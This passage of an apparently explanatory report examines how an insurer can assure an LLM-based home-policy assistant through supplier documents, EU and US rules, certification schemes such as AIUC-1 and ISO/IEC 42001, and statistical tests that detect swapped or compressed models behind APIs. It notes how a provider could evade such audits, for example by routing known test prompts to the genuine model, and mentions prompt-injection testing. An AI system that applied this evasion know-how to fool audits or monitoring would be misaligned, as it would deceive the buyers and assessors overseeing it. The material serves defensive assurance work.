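| Model provider | Model developer | A "Model Security Manifest" with a component list, a model card and evidence of robustness |
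| Orchestrated service provider | A platform between model and builder, if there is one | An "Assurance Pack" with compliance reports and data-handling procedures |
| Cloud service provider | The firm that hosts the software | Compliance reports on its infrastructure |
| Application provider | Builder | An "Application Assurance Report" that combines all of this with its own audits and security tests, plus a component list for the whole application |
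| AI customer | Insurer | Records of its own use, such as staff training and a register of supplier risks |

The builder also has to pass the insurer's requirements on to its own suppliers. If the insurer must comply with the EU's data protection law, the builder is supposed to write matching duties into its contracts with the model developer and any platform. It then keeps a ledger that links each promise it makes to the insurer with a supplier's promise and the evidence for it. However, a large developer may refuse to change its standard terms, and the builder would then have to find another supplier or promise the insurer less.

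The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers against trying to assess every supplier in the chain. The insurer should instead examine the builder's own credentials, ask how the builder vets its suppliers, and spot-check the evidence, for example in the manifest of an important model. Its contract should require the assurance report before signing and regularly afterwards, and give the insurer the right to audit both the report and the evidence behind it. The insurer also needs named people responsible for supplier risk, legal compliance, and the fit between the assistant and the business.

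The assurance report is mainly about security. A builder could complete it without stating how often the assistant promises cover that a policy excludes, because the guidelines leave the customer to monitor the quality and fairness of the output. The guidelines also tell the builder to combine its suppliers' evidence with its own, but don't say how. The report could therefore include a developer's evidence of robustness alongside the builder's security test without anyone checking whether the developer's evidence still holds once the model can read customers' attachments.

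A builder can also answer the Alliance's 320-question questionnaire once and place its answers in a public registry, which saves answering each customer separately. Bregkou compares the matrix with several laws and standards. Of the matrix's 247 controls, 50 have a full counterpart in the EU AI Act, 112 have a partial one and 85 have none. Because this comparison starts from the controls rather than the Act's requirements, it does not show how much of the Act a builder satisfies by following the matrix.

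Other schemes divide the work differently. CoSAI's *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, has a separate role for data providers, which the matrix lacks. Two suppliers that follow different schemes could each leave the same task to the other, so the insurer's contract should name the task as well as the scheme. In the burst pipe case, someone has to guarantee that the document store contains every amendment and that the search finds them. The insurer is better placed to guarantee the first and the builder the second.

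### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which include LLMs, to give documentation to firms that build on their models. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. It must describe, among other things, the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, how the model interacts with outside software, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of most open models are exempt.

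The minimum list does not include test results. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to document evaluation results, but that documentation is meant for the EU's AI Office. A builder could therefore receive everything on the list without getting any accuracy figures, although a developer would struggle to explain a model's limits without providing some.

Article 13 applies to high-risk systems and is closer to a FactSheet, because it concerns the whole system. The firm that supplies such a system must give the organisation using it instructions that cover, among other things:

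- the intended purpose, and foreseeable misuse that could cause harm
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and what could reduce them
- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- the measures for human oversight
- planned changes, maintenance and how to collect logs.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The EU then amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

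Article 13 probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's assistant even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not answering questions about home policies. The builder must still ensure that customers know they are dealing with software. The amendments did not postpone that duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

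So the Act entitles the builder to information about the model and the customer to know that she is talking to a machine, but it does not entitle the insurer to know how often the assistant is wrong. The insurer can require this information by copying the Article 13 list into its contract, even if the service is low-risk.

### An example from public procurement

A large buyer can make disclosure a condition of sale. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets this condition for LLMs that US federal agencies buy. The memo implements an executive order on ideological bias, so vendors must provide documents that help an agency judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral.

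An agency must request at least four things: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad output. OMB notes that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. If an agency needs more, it can ask about the model's standing instructions, the output that filters block, attack testing and the results of bias tests. It can also ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose any instructions, filters or fine-tuning that vendor has added.

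Only the last item describes the workflow, and it is optional. Agencies must also request information about models built into other products, but the minimum list does not mention the vendor's own additions. An agency could therefore buy something like the insurer's assistant and receive little beyond the developer's card and a user guide. OMB acknowledges that firms further from the developer usually have less information and depend on the developer's cooperation for what they can provide.

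The memo has more force than a voluntary FactSheet. Under the memo, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The objection to self-evaluation applies to every document discussed so far. A contract makes false statements riskier for the vendor only if the buyer can discover them.

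The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, has written its own AI contract language, which was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

### Why documents alone do not produce well-founded trust

Even a complete set of documents may not lead the insurer to trust the assistant to the right degree. Balayn and colleagues found some reasons for this in more than 60 hours of recorded interviews across 12 private organisations. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two LLM providers and only one worked for an insurer, which means much of the evidence about customers comes from their suppliers.

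A consultant at one provider thought a white paper on how the company developed its model had made it easier to win over a customer. Customers had reason to want such explanations, because two thirds of the consumer organisations expressed distrust of LLM-based services or their components. Those in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals worried about errors and users' privacy.

People also trusted services for reasons that had little to do with the services themselves. Another consultant attributed much of the provider's success to trust in the company, and doubted that customers would treat a firm with a different history the same way. An engineer at a customer company said that the company would not have felt comfortable adopting the supplier's LLM without a long, good relationship over the supplier's earlier software. Five product managers found it reassuring that another organisation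 trusted the same service or provider, or used any LLM-based service at all.

A supplier's reputation is some evidence, because a supplier with a good record is more likely to answer questions honestly and fix faults. But success with conventional software is a weak guide to how well a model interprets policy exclusions, and the supplier's other customers may also have relied on its reputation. One product manager saw the danger in a long relationship and suggested that "trust but verify" might be better.

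Verifying was hard because the supply chains involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, far more than one customer could get to know. Customers also misread what they were told. One distrusted a service because they did not understand that a filter could catch the model's bad output, and others failed to reconsider their trust after suppliers updated a component. Inside the chain, some people wrongly assumed that someone else had handled a risk. A product manager at a provider said such problems moved down the chain without anyone addressing them.

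Two participants said that a supplier's need to win trust, combined with constraints such as trade secrets, could lead it to give misleading signals. An insurer can't detect misleading signals in a supplier's documents by reading more documents from the same supplier.

As mentioned earlier, some people relied on parties they did not trust, because they had competing interests or lacked alternatives. Thirteen employees of LLM providers, for example, distrusted their employer over the ethics of its services but stayed to keep their jobs. Balayn and colleagues suggest that firms similarly adopt AI they do not trust because of market pressure. This is plausible for an insurer whose rivals all have chatbots and whose builder can choose among only a few leading models, but the interviews contain little direct evidence that customers behave this way.

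Balayn and colleagues advise aiming for well-informed trust between neighbours in the supply chain. The insurer would examine the builder closely and rely on the builder's judgement of the model developer and its data suppliers. This resembles the Cloud Security Alliance's advice and has the same weakness, because one careless builder can mislead all of its customers. Balayn and colleagues also suggest changing what the customer has to trust. If nobody can fully test a model, the contract can make its producer responsible for testing and correcting the service after launch. The insurer can then check each month whether new test results have arrived, which is much easier than checking whether the model deserves trust.

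### A declaration for the insurer's assistant

The declaration below is an invented example that uses results from the earlier profile of the assistant. It follows the FactSheet's main headings but adds each part's assumptions about the others and each firm's responsibilities. The builder would have little reason to volunteer the reliability and fairness results, so the insurer should agree on the items, tests and limits with the builder before testing starts. The insurer would still need other evidence that its customers are using the assistant described here.

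| Item | Builder's declaration |
| --- | --- |
| Service | Home policy assistant, configuration 4.2, tested in November 2026. Earlier declarations remain available. |
| Intended use | Written questions from private customers about what their home policy covers. Not for deciding claims, giving legal advice or explaining other policies. |
| Model | One commercial model, fixed version, no fine-tuning. Developer's model card attached. We know nothing about the training data beyond what the developer has disclosed. |
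| Workflow | Input filter; policy lookup through the customer's own login; document search; draft; check by an LLM judge from a different developer; human review of the drafts it holds back, about 7 percent. |
| Instructions | Answer only from the retrieved clauses, ask for missing dates, and pass doubtful cases to staff. Full text available to the insurer in confidence. |
| Results for the parts | The search finds every applicable clause for 95 percent of questions. With those clauses, 97 percent of drafts are right. The checker stops 80 percent of wrong drafts and 2 percent of right ones. We tested each part on the material it receives in the assistant. |
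| Reliability | 4 false promises of cover in 1,000 answers; true rate could be 0.9 percent. Limit 0.5 percent: **not shown**. |
| Privacy | No disclosures in 3,000 conversations; true rate could be 0.1 percent. Limit 0.1 percent: **met**. |
| Security | No successful attacks in 500 attempts; true rate could be 0.6 percent. Limit 1 percent: **met**. |
| Fairness | 98.8 percent right for first-language customers, 95.8 percent for others. Limit 2 points: **not met**. |
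| Known weakness | The checker sees only the clauses that the search returned. Most of the wrong drafts it passes involve a missing clause, often an amendment. |
| Not tested | Photographs, and conversations of more than ten messages. |
| Responsibilities | Builder: lookup, search, filter, checker, monthly retests and vetting of suppliers. Insurer: complete and current policy documents, trained reviewers and customer complaints. |
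| Changes | We issue a new declaration whenever the model, instructions, search, tools or checks change, with 30 days' notice except for urgent security fixes. We retest the search whenever the insurer changes its wordings. |
| Testing | We ran all the tests ourselves. No independent assessor took part. |
| Signed | Head of product, 1 December 2026 |

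## Certificates from independent assessors

The builder's declaration admits that no independent assessor took part. If the insurer wants an outside opinion, it can ask for a certificate, and a growing number of firms offer them. How much it learns depends first on what the assessor examined. A certificate can attach to any of four objects:

- the organisation's management system, meaning the way the builder assigns responsibility, handles risks and corrects mistakes in its AI work
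- a product or service, such as the assistant in one configuration
- a model, whoever ends up using it
- one test result, such as a score on a fixed set of questions on a certain day.

A builder with a certificate for its management system may put the badge on the assistant's web page. The insurer can easily misread the certificate even if everything in it is true.

### A certified management system

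ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the management system. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited certification body audits the organisation in two stages, first reviewing the management system's documents and design, then checking how well the system operates. The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

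ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to have certain processes but lets it decide much of what they should achieve. The British Standards Institution (BSI, unrelated to the German security office with the same abbreviation) compared the standard with the EU AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems. The Act requires design, verification and validation for each AI system. According to the slides by BSI (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 addresses this only through process-level requirements and controls that the organisation can select.

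Suppose the assistant's builder has this certificate. The auditor may have confirmed that the builder tests every release, that a named manager signs off the results and that complaints reach the right team. The insurer still doesn't know how often the search misses an amendment. The builder could have measured a high rate of false promises, recorded it as a risk and accepted it, all while following its own process.

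The certificate has some value because a working management system makes the builder more likely to retest the assistant after a change and to admit faults. A test shows only how the assistant performed on the day of the test. But if the builder sells ten assistants, the same certificate may cover all ten, including the worst one.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 applies to the service itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. Certification usually covers specific products rather than the whole firm, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, whose own customer service agent is certified. The insurer's assistant would probably qualify for certification.

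The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society controls cover misuse for cyberattacks or other catastrophic harm. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the controls, and several are closely relevant to the assistant. The builder has to keep one customer's data from reaching another, stop the agent from using tools beyond its authority, and flag high-risk output for human review. It also needs a plan for invented answers that cost customers a lot of money. Fewer controls apply to an internal agent with little access to data.

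Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the first audit firm authorised to assess against the standard, describes the process:

1. AIUC looks for gaps in the provider's policies, documents and safeguards.
2. AIUC works with the provider to close them.
3. AIUC tests the agent in production for problems such as hallucinations, prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls.
4. An independent auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the provider conforms to the standard.

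AIUC then issues the certificate. The whole process takes about four to ten weeks. The tests draw on more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs, according to the audit firm Sensiba. The certificate is valid for 12 months if someone outside the provider repeats the technical tests at least every three months. The provider receives a certificate, a badge for its website and an audit report. Customers will usually see the badge first, but they need the audit report, which contains the test results.

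For an LLM-based service, the best feature of AIUC-1 is that testers attack the running agent, so the test covers the model, tools and filters together. The controls mostly cover the model as a supplier's product, requiring the builder to vet its developer on matters such as data handling and security, and to keep model cards on file. This emphasis on the running agent seems right, given how much a workflow can change a model's results.

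The reliability tests check only for hallucinations and unauthorised tool calls, and the wrong answer about the kitchen floor arguably involved neither. The assistant summarised real clauses faithfully and made only authorised tool calls. A tester would catch the error only by comparing the answer with the customer's full policy. The builder might also have the assistant certified with sample documents before the insurer has loaded its own, so the insurer should ask whose documents the testers used.

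Neither Fin nor CompliancePoint gives a pass mark for the tests. Fin says that the evaluation identifies vulnerabilities and the provider then mitigates them, but not how many errors may remain. Even 5,000 scenarios may include too few on a particular topic to rule out an unacceptable error rate. If 100 of them concerned policy exclusions and the assistant handled all 100 correctly, its true error rate on exclusions could still be about 3 percent, six times the insurer's limit for false promises.

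The accounting firm KPMG has obtained the certificate for one of its agentic tools. KPMG's Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the testers found no critical or major vulnerabilities. They may have found minor ones, and a customer would want to know who decided which were minor. Tahirkheli also advised against certifying every agent, because the effort should match an agent's purpose, authority and access. By that measure, the assistant falls in the middle, because it can't pay claims but can open policies, and its answers influence expensive decisions.

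In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls over security and related matters. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

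The combination makes sense, because SOC 2 was not designed for problems such as prompt injection and AIUC-1 avoids repeating general security requirements. But the two parts can differ in scope. The SOC 2 part might cover all the builder's hosting while the AIUC-1 part covers only the version of the assistant sold to small brokers. An insurer should check whether both parts cover the product it is buying and which edition of the criteria the auditor used. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and the AICPA is taking comments until mid-January on proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

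### BSI's assessment for adapted models

In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three schemes, for high-risk biometrics, LLM performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). In the LLM scheme, *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI runs independent technical tests on a client's adapted model, as the client has implemented it and in realistic use cases. BSI measures whether the output is accurate, relevant, safe and reliable. It presents the service as an assessment, not a certification, so the insurer should expect evidence about performance in a particular test, with no promise of continued supervision.

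"Implemented" could mean that BSI tests the model with the builder's instructions, or that it tests the whole assistant, including the search, checker and reviewer. Testing the whole assistant would give the insurer far more useful evidence. The insurer can tell which one BSI tested only from the report's description of the test setup.

BSI also certifies management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, audits the operational controls for AIUC-1. The assistant's builder could therefore show the insurer three documents with BSI's name on them, one about the builder's organisation, one about its controls for the agent and one about the adapted model's output. If the insurer reads only one, it should probably be the one about the model's output.

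### Two Austrian schemes

TRUSTIFAI is a joint venture of the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA, a software research centre in Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz. Under its TRUSTED AI scheme, assessors check whether an AI system has the quality and trustworthiness needed for a defined application. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release, lists what they consider: technical performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. A client can start with a gap analysis, go on to technical inspections and finish with a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA.

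The verdict covers only one application, which fits the argument by Mock and colleagues that nobody can certify a foundation model for every use. The release doesn't include thresholds or a validity period, so the insurer would have to ask for both. It should also ask who did the preparatory work, because TÜV AUSTRIA signs the certificate and part-owns the firm that helps clients prepare for it.

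Know Center, a research company with offices in Graz and Vienna, awards a seal to AI tools, services, systems or models. Its own experts review each application against seven criteria: human oversight, security and data protection, fairness and transparency, sustainability, digital humanism, digital sovereignty, and whether the product makes economic sense. The last four are less common in this kind of assessment.

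The seal is valid for 24 months and has a unique ID. Holders commit to regular internal checks, and Know Center can withdraw the seal if quality declines.

The insurer would worry that reliability is not one of the seven criteria, although the reviewers may consider it under another heading. It would also worry about the assessment that applicants need from a research or prototype phase. A prototype of the assistant would probably have searched a few hundred tidy sample documents, while the finished assistant has to search thirty years of wordings. A reviewer who relied heavily on the prototype would miss this difference.

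### A German audit catalogue and a public grade

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services called AIC4. It dates from 2021 and adds machine learning criteria, such as robustness, data quality and bias, to the office's older catalogue for cloud security. An auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report, which the customer can read criterion by criterion. The customer has to judge whether the reported level of performance is enough, which takes more effort than looking for a seal but gives the customer more information.

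AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades the safety of AI chat systems. Its first full version, released in December 2024, tested chat systems with thousands of prompts in twelve categories of harm and graded them from "poor" to "excellent" by their share of unsafe replies. MLCommons graded both bare models and systems with added safeguards, and listed them separately. An insurer that sees an AILuminate grade for the model inside its assistant should check whether the grade is for the bare model or for a system with safeguards. Even a grade for the complete assistant would cover general harms such as violent or hateful content, and would not be lowered if the assistant falsely told a customer that a loss was covered.

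### How the schemes combine their evidence

The table compares how the schemes handle evidence about the model and the workflow.

| Scheme | Object | Model evidence | Workflow evidence | Rule for the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Indirect, through the organisation's processes | Indirect, through the same processes | Auditor judges conformity; no required level of performance |
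| AIUC-1 | Usually one product | Vetting of the developer; model cards | Attacks on the running agent; code, settings and logs | Auditor judges the applicable controls; Fin and CompliancePoint give no pass marks for tests |
| BSI's LLM assessment | Adapted model as implemented | Tested within the implementation | Tested as far as the implementation includes it | Measurable criteria; overview gives no formula |
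| TRUSTED AI | AI system for one application | Technical inspection of the system | Same inspection, plus secure software development | None in the press release |
| Know Center | Tool, service, system or model | Expert review | Expert review, including human oversight | None in the public summary |
| AIC4 | AI cloud service | Criteria such as robustness and bias | Cloud security controls | Auditor reports on each criterion |
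| AILuminate | Bare model or system | Replies to test prompts | Only if the graded system has a workflow | Published grades based on unsafe replies |

AILuminate has the clearest rule because it combines results of a single kind. The commercial schemes have to combine different kinds of evidence, which is harder, and their public descriptions include no equivalent of Bena and colleagues' hypergraph, which specifies in advance which sets of checks are enough. AIUC-1 and BSI's LLM assessment avoid part of this problem by testing the model and workflow together. For anything the tests don't cover, an auditor has to weigh policies, settings and supplier documents by professional judgement, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same assistant.

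A draft international standard, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), may help. It gives guidance to organisations that design AI certification schemes, so it would be a natural place to ask every scheme to publish its rule. The public could comment on the draft until 3 November 2026.

### Who pays and who decides the scope

In all these schemes the provider applies for the certificate and normally pays for it. In AIUC-1 it also chooses its auditor. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and inflated ratings followed. Audit firms want repeat business, and Zeltser reports that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

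The provider also has a lot of influence over the scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the provider decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. The assistant's builder could leave out the attachment reader, the part most exposed to hidden instructions, and still get an accurate certificate for the rest. Zeltser advises buyers to look for the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows in the report, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

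Zeltser also warns that providers can satisfy some safety and society controls with documents alone. This is clearest for the society controls, because under CompliancePoint's list providers can "implement or document" safeguards against misuse. The warning seems too broad for the safety controls, because the same list includes quarterly third-party tests for harmful and off-topic output.

The biggest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants close gaps, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Schellman emphasises that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. That protects the independence of the last step, but the auditor still depends on tests by a company that has just spent weeks helping the applicant pass. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence by its weakest point, so a good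 grade for the auditor would not make up for a poor one for the tester.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since failures of certified agents would cost them money. This is a serious argument, and most certifiers have no similar stake. It is stronger the more of each loss AIUC bears itself. A company that mainly earns commission on another insurer's policies loses less from a bad certificate and still gains from every sale.

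Even a company that bears every loss would notice only failures that lead to claims. If the assistant wrongly promises cover, the customer complains and somebody pays, but if it wrongly denies cover, she may give up and pay for the floor herself. An underwriter therefore has less reason to test for wrong denials, although they harm customers just as much.

AIUC-1 has some outside influence to balance this. According to KPMG, a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large American companies helps shape the standard. Such people often buy AI agents, so they have good reason to want strict tests. But KPMG is joining the consortium, so at least one certificate holder will have a say in the rules it has to meet.

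### The British attempt to improve assessors

Honest assessors can still lack the skills or access they need. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) examines both problems in the United Kingdom, where more than 524 companies sell AI assurance. The department found that the quality of their work was unclear. It cites an estimate that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. No existing certificate of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

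Assessors told the department that they struggle to hire people who combine knowledge of machine learning, law and governance. Their clients often withhold information, either to protect trade secrets or because they don't know what an assessor needs. An assessor of the insurer's assistant would face this problem getting information from three parties, since the builder holds the logs, the insurer holds the policy documents and the developer holds the details of the model.

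The department considered three ways to raise quality: supporting professional certification or registration for individual assessors, certification of methods such as bias audits, or accreditation of assurance firms. It chose to start with individual assessors. Certifying a method now might suggest a consensus that does not exist, because best practice is still changing. Certification can also be slow, and the department points to a security scheme in which approval takes six months to a year on average. It judged the market too immature for firm-level accreditation to achieve much yet, and left certification of AI products out of the roadmap.

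These reasons are sensible, but the department's chosen remedy does little about incentives. The provider still pays a well-trained, registered assessor, who still wants to be hired again next year. Accreditation, which the department has postponed, would help most with conflicts of interest, because the accreditor checks that a firm works impartially as well as competently.

The roadmap is more concrete about access. It lists what assessors may need, including the system's intended limits, its training data and records of updates, and notes that different services need different depths of access. It suggests shared guidelines, transparency standards and secure environments in which an assessor can examine a system without taking confidential data away. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such an environment. The department also promised £11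 million for new assurance methods.

In June 2026, the government launched the consortium that is due to carry out much of this work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). At its launch, the consortium planned to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on the profession. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement and innovation, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The map would be the most useful of the three products for the insurer, which could copy it into its contract with the builder.

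### Do certified services fail less often?

An insurer would most like to know whether certified services go wrong less often than uncertified ones, but Fin, Schellman and Zeltser cite no comparison of the two. Fin says that certification does not guarantee a safe agent, and recommends that buyers still assess the risks and monitor performance themselves.

Comparing the incident rates of certified and uncertified services would take a lot of data. If 4 percent of uncertified services had a serious incident in a year and certification halved that rate, a study would need more than 1,100 services in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. AIUC-1 is probably too new to supply that much data. Careful firms may also be more likely to apply, so their services could fail less often even if certification changed nothing. This would matter less to the insurer than to a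 regulator, since a certificate that only identifies careful firms is still useful to a buyer. It would become less useful once every firm needed one to make a sale.

Researchers could reduce the problem by following the same services before and after certification, or by comparing applicants that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Both designs need incident records, which providers rarely publish. AIUC may be able to supply some, because it should have records from its insurance business of which certified agents led to claims.

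## Checking that the running service is the one that was assessed

An assessment covers one configuration, but the service can change the day after the assessor signs the report. Suppose an assessor tests the insurer's assistant in November. In January, the developer starts serving a compressed version of the model to save money, the builder rewords an instruction, and the insurer loads the new year's policy wordings. The web page still carries the badge, although all three parties have changed the service. The insurer knows about its own wordings and may hear about the instruction, but neither the insurer nor the builder can see that the developer compressed the model.

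*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recalls three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered users of the social network X after its standing instructions had been altered. The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. A fixed model name offers only limited protection. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of personal details in medical records, warns that Amazon's Bedrock service can update a model without changing its identifier. The study therefore limits its findings to the models Bedrock served during the weeks it was conducted.

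After the assessment, an insurer can look for changes to the service by comparing outputs, asking for a signed record from the hardware, or having the builder commit to records that someone else can re-run.

### Comparing outputs

Asking a model what it is is a poor check of its identity. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told three other models in their instructions that they were Meta's LLaMA, and their answers about their identity became much less accurate. Benchmarks are also poor at revealing compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Compression lowered one Llama model's score on a general knowledge test only from 78.17 to 77.84. Comparing replies word for word has the opposite problem, because it can flag a difference when the model is the same. Even with random choice switched off, replies from commercial services never exactly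 matched those from a local copy of the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole collections of replies. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the endpoint (the address at which a provider serves the model) and to a trusted copy. The similarity of two replies to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test then calculates:

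D = (average similarity within the endpoint's replies) + (average similarity within the trusted copy's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both collections come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To see whether a positive value could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two collections many times and recalculate D each time. If the original D is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, this suggests that the sources differ.

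With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 endpoints from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. These results are too old to describe those companies today, but they show that differences were common among well-known suppliers.

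A difference does not prove fraud or even lower quality, because a provider may have implemented a setting differently. In a coding test, D accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. Finding no difference is also weak evidence if the provider is determined to cheat. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when about a fifth of the replies came from a compressed model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

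Substitution on that scale could still matter to the insurer. If the genuine model makes a false promise of cover in 0.4 percent of answers and a cheap substitute does so in 2 percent, sending a fifth of the questions to the substitute raises the overall rate to 0.72 percent, which is above the insurer's limit of 0.5 percent.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. It audited 24 endpoints from three such services by fingerprinting, which matches replies to known models. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official models. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

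Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence of which model is running, and that it gives no information about the seller's intent. A pass covers only the period of measurement. The results don't carry over to a builder that buys directly from a developer or through a documented cloud service, but they still show that the insurer should ask where the builder buys its access.

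### When honest changes look like fraud

The output tests described so far compare a service with one reference configuration, which is a problem if the provider is allowed to use several. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied services that write code, where providers may legitimately change the system prompt (the standing instructions) or switch a model's reasoning mode. They served one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine permitted configurations and applied six published tests. Every test wrongly rejected the honest service in at least one configuration, and three, including the test by Gao and colleagues, rejected it whenever reasoning was off.

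Another of the six was KBF, which identifies a model by the wrong answers it gives repeatedly near the limits of its knowledge. *KBF* (2026) reports that it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, with no false alarms in 16 controls. Lu and colleagues found that KBF wrongly rejected 67.5 percent of the audits in one permitted reasoning mode. The two results are compatible if the 16 controls used the same configuration as the reference, as the term "same-reference controls" suggests.

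A more tolerant test would not solve this, because any tolerance wide enough to accept the permitted configurations would also accept altered models. Lu and colleagues measured how far each variant's behaviour was from the default. Three permitted configurations had median distances between 4.6 and 13.5, while three altered versions of the model, including a compressed one and one that no longer refused requests, had median distances between 1.7 and 3.1. Collecting more data made the false alarms worse, because a larger sample detects harmless differences more reliably.

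Their solution is to list the permitted configurations as part of the provider's claim. The auditor measures the genuine model in each configuration, then accepts the service only if a single one explains all the evidence. With this list, the false alarm rate on the Qwen service fell from 68.6 to 1.4 percent. Across all the experiments, the method had an average AUC above 0.99, compared with less than 0.77 for the older tests. AUC is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service.

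The insurer could put a similar list in its contract, but it should be much shorter. Lu and colleagues treat a new system prompt as harmless because their customers pay for a particular model. The insurer relies on an assessment of the model and the instructions together, so it should list only instructions that an assessor has tested. Even with this list, the audit could miss a change the developer makes to a commercial model, because the auditor gets the reference replies from the developer's own endpoint and they would change too.

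### Comparing a service with its own past

The builder can detect a change by the developer by comparing the endpoint's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues send it the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which are the model's scores for the most likely next tokens. These scores fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over several requests. It detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one endpoint hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

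Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and detected 36 likely changes across six of the providers. The rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the provider reveals log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, 23 percent of reachable endpoints revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, so that even a tiny change alters its replies, and demonstrates the method on 131 endpoints.

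Frequent checks need a strict alarm level. At the usual 5 percent level, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. A level of 0.1 percent would reduce this to about nine. At any level, comparing the endpoint with its past behaviour can't reveal a substitute that was already in place when the checks began.

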